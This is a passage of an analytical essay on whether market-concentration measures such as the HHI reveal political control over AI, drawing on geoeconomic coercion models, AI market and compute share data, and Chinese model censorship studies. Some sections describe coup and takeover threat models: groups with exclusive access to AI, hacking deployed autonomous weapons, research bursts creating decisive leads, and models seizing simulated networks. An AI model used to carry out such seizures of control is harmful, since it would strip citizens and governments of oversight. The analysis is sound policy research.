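The HHI originated in a study of political control rather than market power. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (Hirschman, 1945) examines how a state can use trade to control other states. Its main example is Nazi Germany, which built up its trade with smaller countries in Central and Eastern Europe during the 1930s.

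His central idea was that a country gains power over a trading partner when stopping the trade would hurt the partner more. Suppose a large country buys $1 billion of goods a year from a small one, which is 40 percent of the small country's exports but only 3 percent of the large country's imports. Both gain from the trade. If it stops, the large country has to find another source for a few goods, while the small one has to find new buyers for almost half of its exports. The small country's government knows this, so the large country may get concessions without ever stopping the trade.

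In *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, Eichengreen calls this Hirschman's "influence effect" and distinguishes it from a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to stockpile resources and shift its purchases to reliable partners. The supply effect also defends a state against another state's influence effect.

A buyer with market power normally pushes down the price it pays, but Germany often paid Eastern European exporters more than the world price. Hirschman accepted that higher prices could buy influence, but denied that influence required them. An official who checked only whether sellers were being underpaid would have concluded that Germany's neighbors were benefiting from the trade.

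Hirschman measured how far a country's trade depended on a few partners by squaring each partner's share, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A country that sends 50 percent of its exports to one partner and 10 percent to each of five others has a sum of squares of 2,500 + 500 = 3,000, and its score on Hirschman's version is the square root, about 55. He applied the measure to trade from 1925 to 1938.

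Hirschman's index uses nearly the same arithmetic as the modern HHI but different shares. He computed a score for each country that might be at risk, using that country's own trade, whereas antitrust agencies compute one score for a whole market, using every seller's share. If ten countries each supply a tenth of the world's wheat, the world market has an HHI of 1,000, but a country that buys all its wheat from one of them has a score of 10,000. The world market's score would be more useful for predicting the price of wheat, and the country's score for predicting whether it will defy its supplier.

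In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), Hirschman recommended his measure wherever concentration means "control by the few", such as when a few producers control an industry. Orris Herfindahl used the sum of squares, without the square root, in his 1950 dissertation on the US steel industry. *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019) says that Herfindahl arrived at it without knowing of Hirschman's work, although Conversable Economist notes that the dissertation mentions Hirschman in a footnote. The economist Gideon Rosenbluth credited Herfindahl with the index in 1955 and publicly corrected himself in 1961, but by then people were used to crediting Herfindahl. Others named the index after Corrado Gini, who had devised a measure of inequality. Hirschman complained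 about these misattributions in a short note in 1964.

Adajar and colleagues trace the formal link between the index and profit margins to Stigler's article on oligopoly, which appeared in the same year. The formula was nearly twenty years old before anyone linked it to prices, and 37 before it had a threshold of 1,800.

This history doesn't prove that the HHI measures political control, since a formula may not measure what its inventor intended. Adajar and colleagues point out that ecologists use the same sum to measure species diversity. In ecology, it gives the probability that two organisms picked at random belong to the same species. Similarly, an HHI of 1,800 means an 18 percent chance that two randomly chosen dollars of sales went to the same firm. Whether the result is informative about prices, power or species diversity depends on what the shares represent.

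### Power as what the target would lose

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, give Hirschman's idea a modern formal version by studying how governments use economic strength to get political results abroad. They treat power as the ability to make a government or firm do something it would not otherwise want to do, such as pay a high price, change a vote at the United Nations or cut off a third country. Market power is therefore a special case of the power they model.

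The target decides whether to comply by comparing two outcomes. Let V₀ be how well off it is while the relationship continues and nobody demands anything. Let V₁ be how well off it would be if the other side carried out its threat and the target then adapted as best it could. If the demand would cost the target c, it complies as long as

V₀ − c ≥ V₁, which is the same as c ≤ V₀ − V₁

Economists call this a participation constraint. Clayton and colleagues define power as the slack in that constraint before any demand is made, V₀ − V₁. This is the largest loss the threatener's demand can impose before the target does better by refusing.

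A hypothetical health ministry runs its hospitals on one company's AI system. The system saves the ministry $130 million a year and costs it $30 million, so the ministry is $100 million better off. The best replacement would leave it $70 million better off, so the company's power over the ministry is $30 million a year. Suppose the company demands that the ministry drop an inquiry into the company's conduct. If the ministry values the inquiry at $20 million, it complies, because complying leaves it $80 million better off and refusing leaves it only $70 million better off. If it values the inquiry at $40 million, it refuses. If a rival's system improves until switching to it would leave the ministry $95 million better off, the company's power falls to $5 million, even though its market share may not have changed.

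The example also shows how using market power can reduce political control. Suppose the company raises its price from $30 million to $60 million. The ministry is then only $70 million better off, the same as with the replacement, so the company has no power over it. The company has already taken in money everything the ministry would give up to avoid switching, which leaves no room for political demands. Keeping the price low would preserve that leverage. Clayton and colleagues reach a related result in their trade model, where a threat to withhold a good is more effective when the good is cheap, because the target then spends more of its budget on it. Antitrust officials who look for high prices would therefore be least worried about the seller with the most unused leverage.

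Their paper describes how the US government used power unrelated to market share during the Suez crisis of 1956. It wanted Britain to withdraw its troops from the canal, so it threatened to sell British pounds and to block emergency loans while the pound was already under attack. Britain withdrew because a currency crisis would have been worse.

The same reasoning applies to rulers who depend on their citizens. A government needs people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so it suffers badly if they refuse. Stead and Hobbs worry that AI could end this dependence by automating the work, the enforcement of laws and the armed forces. Suppose a general strike would do a government 50 units of harm. The government will give up a policy worth 20 to avoid the strike. If automation cuts the harm to 5, it will keep the policy. The citizens have then lost most of their power, even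 if every company's market share is unchanged.

### Why the last few percent matter so much

How much a target would lose depends on how much of a needed input the threatener controls. Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomics*, gives a simplified formula:

power is proportional to Ω × 1/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − ω))

Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on this kind of input, and ω is the share of that spending that the threatener controls. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is high when the target can easily replace one supplier's version with another's. The formula applies when σ is greater than 1. The logarithm contains 1 − ω, the share that the threatener does not control, so power depends on what alternatives the target has left.

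The assumptions for the table below are that Ω is 5 percent, σ is 2, the constant of proportionality is 1, and many tiny suppliers divide the rest of the market.

| Share the threatener controls | Approximate HHI | Target's loss if cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 42.4% | 1,800 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 3.5% |
| 60% | 3,600 | 4.6% |
| 85% | 7,225 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 8,100 | 11.5% |
| 95% | 9,025 | 15.0% |
| 99% | 9,801 | 23.0% |

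Moving from 50 to 60 percent control adds about 1.1 percentage points to the loss, while moving from 85 to 95 percent adds about 5.5, five times as much. The HHI rises by 1,100 points in the first case and 1,800 in the second, less than twice as much. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the comparison between 85 and 95 percent as its main illustration of the "nonlinearity of power."

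Even a small alternative supplier helps a lot. When the outsiders' share grows from 1 to 10 percent, the loss in the table falls by half. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, go further and say that an alternative provider with 10 percent of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the coercion, because a provider of that size may be big enough to serve one such country, even if it could never serve the whole world.

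The claim is limited because the model assumes each target is too small for its switching to change world prices. If the dominant supplier threatened many countries at once, they would all turn to the same small rival, which might not have the capacity. This is a realistic worry for AI because each additional customer requires compute, so a rival with a tenth of the market might be able to serve one health ministry but not forty.

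Clayton and colleagues have also estimated power from 2019 data on trade and production. The United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that a country buys from abroad, and these services are hard to replace. Clayton and colleagues put the elasticity at 1.78 for finance and 6 for other goods and services. Finance is therefore an important source of American power, even though most countries spend little on it. China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

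They think the model helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 hurt Russia less than many expected. After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia had developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. The case fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because Russia could also keep selling oil and gas to China and India.

### Threats across several markets

In the examples so far, the party making the threat controls one input. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that great powers get their strength from joint threats, in which a target that refuses one demand loses several relationships at once. The US government has used access to the dollar system to make European banks stop financing trade between Iran and other countries, although the trade was legal where the banks were based. China's Belt and Road Initiative combines loans, construction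 and manufactured goods, so a government that defaults on a loan risks losing the construction and goods too.

Joint threats can also benefit the target. A government that has more to lose from default is a safer borrower, so it can borrow more. China can ask for political concessions in return, such as not recognizing Taiwan, and the borrower may still be better off.

Suppose a company supplies a government with AI models, cloud computing and cybersecurity, and losing only one of them would do the government 6, 8 or 10 units of harm, respectively. If the company made a demand that would do 20 units of harm, the government would refuse if the company could threaten to withdraw only one service. But if the harms simply add up, withdrawing all three would do 24 units of harm, so the government would comply. The company might have a 25 percent share of each of the three markets, and each market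 might have an HHI below 1,800.

Losing two inputs at once can also hurt the target more than the sum of the losses from losing each alone. In the 2025 paper by Clayton and colleagues, the loss from a cutoff depends on ln(1/(1 − Ω)), where Ω is now the share of the target's total spending that goes to everything the threatener withholds. If the threatener cuts off one input that accounts for 30 percent of spending, this term is 0.36. If it cuts off two such inputs together, the term is 0.92, more than twice as much, because the target can't use either one to make up for the other.

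An HHI calculated separately for each market does not show which firms appear in several of them. Adding the three scores would not help, because the total would be the same whether one company or three unrelated companies held the 25 percent shares. Clayton and colleagues conclude that power is not a direct function of markups or of "a simple concentration index of the sector".

### Frieden's objections to the model

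The political scientist Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, accepts the basic model, which he sums up as "linkage is leverage", but doubts that anyone can easily know the values that go into it. Analysts can estimate what a country would lose if someone cut off its chips or payments. They can't easily estimate how much its government cares about territory, sovereignty or national pride, which determines how much it would lose by meeting a demand. They also can't infer this from the government's behavior, because governments act strategically. V₀ − V₁ is therefore an upper limit on what a target will accept, but doesn't predict whether it will accept a particular demand.

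Frieden also objects to treating a country as a single decision maker. If the army is blocking a concession, a threat to the whole economy may achieve little, while a threat to the army's own foreign aid may work. Similarly, the company in the health ministry example might have little power over the ministry as a whole but a great deal over one minister who would lose office if the hospitals failed. It might also have power over the ministry but little over the inquiry, if the inquiry belongs to a prosecutor who doesn't care about the ministry's budget.

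Threats can also hurt the sender. The good that a target needs most may be the one that the sender's exporters profit from most, and they will lobby against withholding it. Frieden adds that targets can create substitutes under pressure, as Nazi Germany did when it developed polyurethane to replace rubber. Eichengreen makes a similar point about US export controls, which give China a reason to invest in its own technology. Each use of this power encourages the target to escape it, but an alternative that takes five years to build gives the target little protection in the first year.

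The model also covers only one part of political control, getting someone to comply by threatening a loss. Clayton and colleagues deliberately leave out military force, and they note that an investor who buys a controlling stake in a firm can direct it without threats. An actor whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials might not need those people to comply.

### Is the formula at fault, or the way people use it?

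A defender of the HHI can claim much of this work as support. Clayton and colleagues say their measure differs from a simple HHI of trade shares, but they credit Hirschman with the insight that "concentration generates power". In the table above, the loss always rises with the HHI. When the HHI is 1,800 or less, no supplier can have a share above 42.4 percent, and the loss any supplier can threaten is less than a fifth of the loss at a 95 percent share. If the inputs are equally easy to replace, a low HHI does limit what one supplier can extort by withholding one product.

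The condition about replacement matters a lot, however. Suppose two inputs each take 5 percent of the target's spending. The first comes from six equal suppliers whose versions are very hard to substitute for one another (σ = 1.1). One supplier controls 95 percent of the second, but substitutes are easy to find (σ = 6). By Maggiori's formula, any one of the six can threaten a loss of 9.1 percent, while the near-monopolist can threaten only 3 percent. Yet the first market has an HHI of 1,667 and the second more than 9,000.

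An antitrust lawyer could reasonably reply that if buyers can hardly switch among the six suppliers, the suppliers don't belong in the same relevant market. Each is a market of its own, with an HHI of 10,000. On this view, the formula is fine but the market was drawn too widely. The lawyer could also follow Hirschman and compute the index separately for each possible victim, and could raise the warning threshold from 1,800 to somewhere around 7,000, where power begins to rise steeply.

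These repairs would make the index a better guide to threats to withhold inputs. But an analyst would have to know which inputs each target needs and what it could use instead, and someone who knows that can estimate the target's loss directly. The repaired index would still not account for joint threats, armed force or citizens' loss of bargaining power.

In AI, the hardest part would be deciding which systems count as replacements for each other. A government that uses AI to draft letters can switch from the best system to the fifth best and barely notice, but the fifth best may be no help to a government defending its networks against an attacker who has the best. The same companies, with the same sales, would form a moderately concentrated market for the first purpose and something close to a monopoly for the second.

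## How one actor can hold a decisive lead in a moderately concentrated market

The HHI contains only market shares, so a market with an HHI below 1,800 can in principle contain an actor with a decisive lead, as the argument's third step requires. Whether this could happen among real AI companies depends on how far a company's capability can differ from what its sales suggest, and on how long a lead lasts before rivals catch up.

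### What an index below 1,800 rules out

In a market with an HHI of 1,800 or less, the largest firm can hold at most a 42.4 percent share. If one firm has 40 percent of a market and twenty rivals have 3 percent each, the HHI is 1,600 + 180 = 1,780, which counts as moderately concentrated, even though the leader is thirteen times as large as any rival. Four equal firms score 2,500, which counts as highly concentrated, although none of them leads. Someone who fears a single dominant actor would worry more about the first market, despite its lower HHI.

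The example only works with many small rivals, however. For a given number of rivals n, the HHI is lowest when they are all the same size, so the leader's largest possible share s is the solution to

s² + (100 − s)²/n = 1,800

In a market with an HHI of 1,800, the leader's share can be at most 40.3 percent if it has twenty rivals, 37.6 percent if it has ten, and 27.2 percent if it has five. Few companies build frontier AI, so if their market's HHI were below 1,800, the leader's share would probably be well under 42.4 percent, the limit for any number of rivals.

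Because of the cap, any market in which one company has a majority share exceeds the threshold, which is a real point in favor of using the index to assess political control. If the danger is that one company will supply most of the AI that a country's citizens and officials use, the index will flag it, as long as the shares are measured in the right market.

### Which AI market, and whose figures?

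Akimitsu's score of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through one service. On July 20, 2026, the largest provider had 19 percent of the activity there, and no other provider reached 16 percent. Developers who sign up for OpenRouter probably want to switch between models. The data exclude anyone who opens ChatGPT on a phone and any bank that buys directly from one AI company. The score is also a lower bound, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small providers that OpenRouter reports only as a combined total. The same convention applies to the score of 1,410 for cloud platforms, where the top three companies have 63 percent of revenue.

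Some ways of counting give much lower HHI scores. Akimitsu gets about 490 by counting the frontier models each organization produced in 2025, but by this count a lab with one outstanding model is smaller than a lab with five ordinary ones. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, counted business relationships reported in public documents and got the equivalent of 360 for AI models. They note that weighting companies by revenue would probably raise this score.

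Measures based on customers tend to exceed 1,800. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the HHI for the business of running language models for paying users fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. Du calls the market moderately concentrated at the latest score, based on the 2010 threshold of 2,500, but it is highly concentrated under the current guidelines. The three datasets Du describes cover prices and technical features of models, not sales, so the shares are hard to check.

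Two investment firms have published figures on business customers, and each put a company it had invested in first. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic at 32 percent of business usage in mid-2025, with OpenAI at 25 percent and Google at 20 percent. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56 percent of their spending on models, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Both could be right, since Menlo measured usage and Andreessen Horowitz measured spending.

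The consumer market is even more concentrated. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share among chatbot apps fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives another data company's shares for the end of May: 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. These percentages match each assistant's share of the assistants' combined total of about 2.4 billion monthly users, so a person who uses two assistants seems to be counted twice.

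In the table below, "at least" means that the score includes only the companies whose shares the source gives.

| What the shares count | Date | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business relationships | 2022 to 2026 | 360 | Cen and colleagues |
| Frontier models produced | 2025 | about 490 | Akimitsu |
| Usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | at least 1,149 | Akimitsu |
| Running language models for paying users | early 2026 | 2,086 | Du |
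| Business usage | mid-2025 | at least 2,131 | Menlo Ventures |
| Chatbot apps | early 2026 | at least 2,687 | Fortune |
| Monthly users of AI assistants | May 2026 | at least 3,026 | Tech Newsday |
| Large companies' expected spending | 2026 | at least 3,457 | The Decoder |

The highest score is almost ten times the lowest, and the OECD acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) that data on market shares are hard to get. But most of the measures that track customers are above 1,800, which counts against the third step as a description of AI today. Someone who used the threshold as a political warning could reply that AI has already triggered it.

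### Compute and the choice of total

The same problem arises with compute. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. The last column compares them with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then, a total from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

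| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share among the five | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 8.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 3.1% |
| HHI | | about 2,220 | about 210 |

The HHI is 210 if many small users share the rest of the world's chips. Some of the 20 million chips were probably not yet installed, and if only 16 million were running, the HHI would be about 325. Either way, the market is highly concentrated if it includes only the five developers, but unconcentrated if it includes all the world's chip users.

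Which total is right depends on the question. A customer who needs a frontier model can't get one from a chip that recommends videos, so the five-developer total is better for studying prices. The world total is more useful for estimating how much compute a government could take over in an emergency, since it could reassign many of those chips. With either total, the index reveals little about who leads. Five equal developers would score 2,000, so most of the 2,220 comes from counting only five developers. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million. If the other estimates stay fixed, the low end puts DeepMind third, just ahead of Meta, and the high end puts it first by a wide margin. Moving DeepMind from one end of that range to the other changes the index only from about 2,220 to 2,450.

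Control of compute can also shift without a merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center, with a capacity of about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from xAI, now part of SpaceX. If the December figures had included that lease, the HHI among the five would have been about 140 points higher, an increase that would exceed the 100-point threshold if it came from a merger.

Even the world score could rise quickly. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Within five years they use about 80 percent. If they split it evenly, they alone contribute 3,200 points, although neither has bought a competitor. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and limits on chip production would eventually slow such growth.

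### Exclusive access

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. One of their main worries is exclusive access, where only a few people can use AI systems that surpass human experts at tasks such as hacking, designing weapons and planning political strategy. They argue that different groups could keep each other in check if everyone had such systems, but that nothing comparable would restrain a group that had them alone.

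Sales are a poor guide to exclusive access because companies use new models internally before they sell them. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it the following April. Neither model had any market share during those months. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, from the public.

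They also expect fewer organizations to compete at the frontier. Training runs are getting more expensive, and a government might merge the leading efforts into one national project for security, which could give that project a lead of many years. If companies dropped out because of costs, the HHI would rise and the threshold would register the change. But the HHI would not capture a national project that sold nothing, because the project would have no market share.

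### How four months could become three years

Davidson and colleagues also argue that the gap could widen because AI could speed up AI research. A better system does research faster, which produces a still better system. They cite Davidson's estimate, from a paper then in preparation, of a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research.

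Suppose a company's nearest rival is four months behind. Once each company automates its research, it progresses at nine times the ordinary speed for four months, then returns to the ordinary speed. The table shows each company's progress from when the leader automates, measured in months of progress at the ordinary speed.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
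|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 months |
| 2 | 18 | −2 | 20 months |
| 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 months |
| 6 | 38 | 18 | 20 months |
| 8 | 40 | 36 | 4 months |

The gap peaks at three years of progress, which Davidson and colleagues compare to the difference between GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. The gap exceeds one year for six months, then shrinks to its original size. If the leader keeps up the ninefold speed instead of slowing down, the gap stays at three years while the rival goes through its own burst. The leader might also prolong its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their training. If it kept its new systems to itself and customers had no reason to switch, the HHI would be the same in month 4 as in month 0.

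The result depends heavily on the starting gap. If the rival starts only one month behind, the gap peaks at nine months of progress. The result also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. But a spy who copied the leader's model in month 4 could close the whole gap in a day. On the 40 percent estimate, a burst this large is less likely than not. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, but none has fully automated it, so nobody has been able to test the estimate.

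### Mythos and the network tests

A milder form of exclusive access has already occurred. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public, but let its own staff and a small number of outside customers use it. It also set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to organizations that run important computer systems, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix weaknesses before others had similar tools.

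Mythos therefore had almost no market share when it was among the most consequential AI systems in the world, so no HHI based on sales or users could have reflected its importance. Anthropic alone decided who could use the model to defend themselves and who had to wait. That was a step toward political control as defined earlier, which is deciding what AI systems may do and for whom, but only a step, because Anthropic didn't overcome any government's resistance. Anthropic was already one of the largest sellers of AI by several of the measures above, so someone who simply watched the biggest companies would have been watching Anthropic.

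AI models' hacking ability has since jumped again. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. In April Mythos became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. In December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its most difficult network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

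The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Pass-or-fail tests also make progress look more sudden than it is, because a steadily improving model may go from never succeeding to always succeeding as it passes the required level. Still, one company's models made this jump within months, and nobody would have predicted it from sales figures. The tests measure ability directly, so they are much better evidence about a capability lead than any measure of concentration.

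They are also evidence that leads are short. By December at the latest, OpenAI had models that could do more in these tests than Mythos had shown eight months earlier.

### How quickly rivals catch up

OpenAI's lead with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, is the best documented of recent years. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model when the paper was drafted that September. A little over a year later, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers without a fixed list of questions. OpenAI's newest model still ranked first, but users would have preferred its answer to the fourth-ranked lab's only 57.7 percent of the time. One of the top four labs, xAI, was less than two years old.

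This history also weakens the third step because the market was highly concentrated while GPT-4 was ahead. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent, which gives an HHI of at least 2,470. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one seller gives at least 4,810. Du's scores for early 2023 and early 2024 are also far above 1,800. So the clearest example of one company leading the field comes from a market above the threshold. Market shares then changed more slowly than capability. In November 2024 OpenAI still had far more users than its rivals, although several had nearly caught up on quality.

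Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect catching up to remain easy. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, they argue that the world's best model is enormously expensive to build but cheap to match six months later. They count about four companies at the frontier, which would give an HHI of at least 2,500, but consider the market fiercely competitive. OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) in early 2025, and by August a better one cost $1.25.

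Their first reason is that researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Their second is that performance rises slowly with compute. If doubling performance takes a thousand times as much compute, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute still gets 79 percent of the leader's performance. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported in late 2024 that it had trained a better model than GPT-4 for just over $5 million. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. They concede that the DeepSeek figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model.

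The halving of costs can't support the claim about six months by itself. Over six months it cuts the cost of matching a model by only about 40 percent, so a billion-dollar model would still cost almost $600 million to match. Over two years the cost falls to an eighth, or $125 million. The six-month claim therefore depends on rivals being content with a model slightly worse than the leader's. Such a model is fine for most customers, but it may not be enough for someone defending a network against the leader's model.

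More recent evidence also suggests that leads are short. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress, the same starting gap as in the worked example. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The OECD also finds that models stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months.

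Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best of them, from China, trailed the best public models by about three months in December. The gap seems to be wider in hacking, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The two estimates use different methods, but the difference is a reason not to rely on overall scores when assessing one dangerous ability.

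Davidson and colleagues list some evidence of this kind themselves. They cite a dataset of expensive models in which four groups had trained one by 2020 and more than twenty had done so since. They also mention cheap imitation, theft of models and rising profits as forces that could add competitors. Writing in April 2025, they thought the forces toward fewer competitors were stronger overall, but the evidence since then has mostly gone against them.

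Much of the disagreement is about how much a lag of a few months matters. Goldstein and Salib measure the lag in calendar time. If progress continues at its ordinary speed, a rival six months behind has a model that is six months of progress worse, but if the leader has just gone through the burst in Davidson's estimate, the gap is more than three years of ordinary progress. The record of rivals catching up quickly is therefore strong evidence about what happens if research speeds up gradually, but much weaker evidence about what happens if it suddenly speeds up ninefold.

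The record also consists mostly of released models, so a public tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show whether the two companies' unreleased models were equally close. Rivals can study a released model and sometimes train their own on its answers, but they can't do this with a secret one. A company that withheld its best systems could therefore slow the process that has kept leads short, although it would give up the revenue from selling them.

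Goldstein and Salib write that little about "other kinds of power" follows from their case against monopoly, and they don't claim that competition would prevent political control. In one scenario they describe, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 but earn profits of only about 1 percent because competition keeps their prices close to cost. They still call such companies immensely powerful.

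### What would make a lead decisive

A lead is decisive only if rivals and governments together could not stop the actor who holds it. Even an actor with sole access to the best model has to use it to gain control of something, such as weapons, communications or a government's own computers, before rivals catch up.

In the worked example, the leader is more than a year ahead for about six months. If it needs two years to build a robot army, its rivals will catch up first, but six months is enough if it needs only a few weeks to break into the systems that a government relies on. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so the leader would not have to defeat everyone. One route they describe is to hack into autonomous weapons that the armed forces have already deployed. This would work only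 if enough of these weapons were in use, so a government can make a lead less decisive by being careful about what it automates.

Governments can also stop a company by ordinary means, such as sending police to arrest its executives and enter its data centers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If either tried to use its models against the state, its suppliers could switch off the machines, or a court could order them to. A company that owned its data centers would be harder to stop, and a government that held the lead itself would be harder still. Secrecy would also make an operation harder to stop.

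No lead in AI has been decisive so far. GPT-4 kept OpenAI ahead for about a year and brought it customers and investment, but no means of resisting a government. Anthropic's lead in hacking with Mythos lasted at most eight months. Anthropic spent part of that time helping other organizations protect themselves, including one of its main competitors.

A much larger lead in the most powerful technology of an earlier time was not decisive either. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet Soviet-backed communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and strong reasons not to use them. An important difference with AI is that the owner of a system could run many copies of it and use them quietly, for purposes far short of war.

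## Who counts as one actor: founders, shareholders and states

The HHI treats each firm as a single decision maker that acts independently of the others. But a government or an investor may influence several firms at once, so that they behave partly like one. The founders, shareholders and employees within a firm may also want different things, and the index does not show which of them is in charge.

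Ten firms with 10 percent of a market each have an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000. If one authority can direct all ten, the HHI should be 100² = 10,000. When an authority directs a group of firms with combined share S, the HHI should rise by S² minus the sum of the firms' squared shares. An authority that directs four of the ten firms adds 1,600 − 400 = 1,200 points, for a total of 2,200.

The correction applies only to the subjects on which the authority gives orders. Ten AI companies could compete on price while all following the same instructions about what their models may say about the head of state or the last election. Customers could still shop among the ten for a cheaper chatbot, but the companies would effectively be a single seller to anyone looking for an honest account of the election.

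### One regulator and many Chinese developers

China's 2023 rules for generative AI give one regulator power over many companies. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that the rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Before a company releases a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, it must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the national internet regulator, which can fine companies or shut them down. The regulator counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024. If those services had equal shares of the market, its HHI would be 42, even though all of them had to satisfy the same regulator.

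To test whether Chinese models behave differently from others, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions concerned events and people that the government is known to have censored. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

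Training on censored Chinese text may be only part of the reason Chinese models refuse more often. If it were the whole reason, the language of the question should matter a lot. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the rules took effect, but it also came out of academic research, so its low refusal rate is weak evidence about the rules. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

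A newer experiment isolates the political element better. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed help with organizing a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China. Four current Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place.

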